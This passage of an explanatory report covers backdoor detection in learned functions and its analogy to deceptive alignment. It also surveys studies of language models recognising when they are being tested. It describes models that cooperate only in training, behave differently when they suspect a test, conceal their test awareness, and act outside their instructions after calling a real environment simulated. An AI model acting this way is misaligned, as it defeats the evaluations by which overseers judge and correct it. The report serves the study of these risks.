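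The defender can therefore count the questions used to label the suspicious input. For 95% confidence on trees with up to 1,000 final labels, the defender raises an alarm at 15 or more questions. This rule works if the change affects fewer than about one input in 400 million. It requires a single run of the tree, with no other inputs and no learning. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer.

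They also describe a method that doesn't relearn the function from examples. The defender picks a random function from the class and checks whether it agrees with the given one on the suspicious input. Functions that disagree more with the given one are exponentially less likely to be picked. This method needs only one random function instead of many votes, and with a suitable starting distribution over the class, its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. They think approximations of it may take less compute on real systems than relearning.

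### A model that behaves well only in training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because backdoors resemble deceptive alignment. Evan Hubinger and others introduced this term in 2019 for the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. In the analogy, the original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the changed function to the deceptive model, the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model doesn't cooperate, and the distribution to the training distribution.

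The theorem initially seems to help with this problem. The Alignment Research Center argues that if the deceptive model differed from the cooperative one on a share of inputs much larger than 1/d, the difference would appear often during training, and training would remove it. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. Any remaining difference should then affect a share of inputs that is small compared with 1/d, in which case the theorem implies that detection is possible in principle.

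The flaw they name is that the game draws its trigger at random from the training distribution. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, and on properties of the architecture and the training data. Relearning from small samples works in the game because a random trigger is unlikely to be connected with the messages in those samples. But a newly trained model might learn the same deceptive behaviour as the first one, for the same reasons, and then all the votes would agree with it. Other methods that look for a more "normal" function nearby could also fail, since training might favour deceptive strategies as more general.

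A mechanistic defence might transfer better, because it could look for the internal process by which a model detects that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues had few examples of such defences. They also pointed out that developers know more than the defender in the game, because developers can examine the whole training process. The Alignment Research Center suggested variants of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's calculations, or the attacker can choose the trigger but must meet some other restriction.

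### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in tests only if it can distinguish them from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. They showed each model records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked whether each record was a test, wording the question in up to five ways. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

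These scores measure what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as upper limits on what models recognise unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The records may also contain accidental clues. In a separate experiment with real interactions, 11.25% of the variation in ratings came from which model had written the replies, a figure that should be zero without such clues.

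Many models also mention the possibility of a test without being asked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, it found that the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly higher than for earlier models. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

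When a model can recognise tests, new cases may not come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a model always behaves well when a conversation looks like a test. A million clean tests would then support a failure rate below 0.0003% for conversations that look like tests, but would give no limit for other conversations. Even if the tests are all independent draws from one source, people's real requests come from another. This shift is in the inputs and can occur with a fixed policy, whereas in the shift caused by optimisation, training changes the policy's replies.

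The difference in inputs does no harm if the model behaves the same way in both settings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments on this, and the evidence is mixed. In a 2025 experiment, changing models' internal signals of being in a test altered their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Another experiment found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. But a 2026 study of reasoning models with openly available weights found at most small effects on their answers.

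Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect in other tests. The increase could mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. It could also mean that the model relies on suspicion of a test to recognise attempts at misuse, in which case real attempts would raise the same suspicion.

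Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In the AISI simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, its attacks are much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

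One response is to make tests resemble real use more closely. OpenAI tried to do this by replaying its employees' tasks, with another language model simulating the responses of the tools that Astra used. When a judge model compared each simulated continuation with the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

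OpenAI then left out every task in which Astra or the older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown such awareness in its reasoning. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at the second-highest severity level than Sol, similar to the 53% reduction at that level and above across all tasks. This suggests that expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Unexpressed awareness could still have an effect, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always express its awareness of tests.
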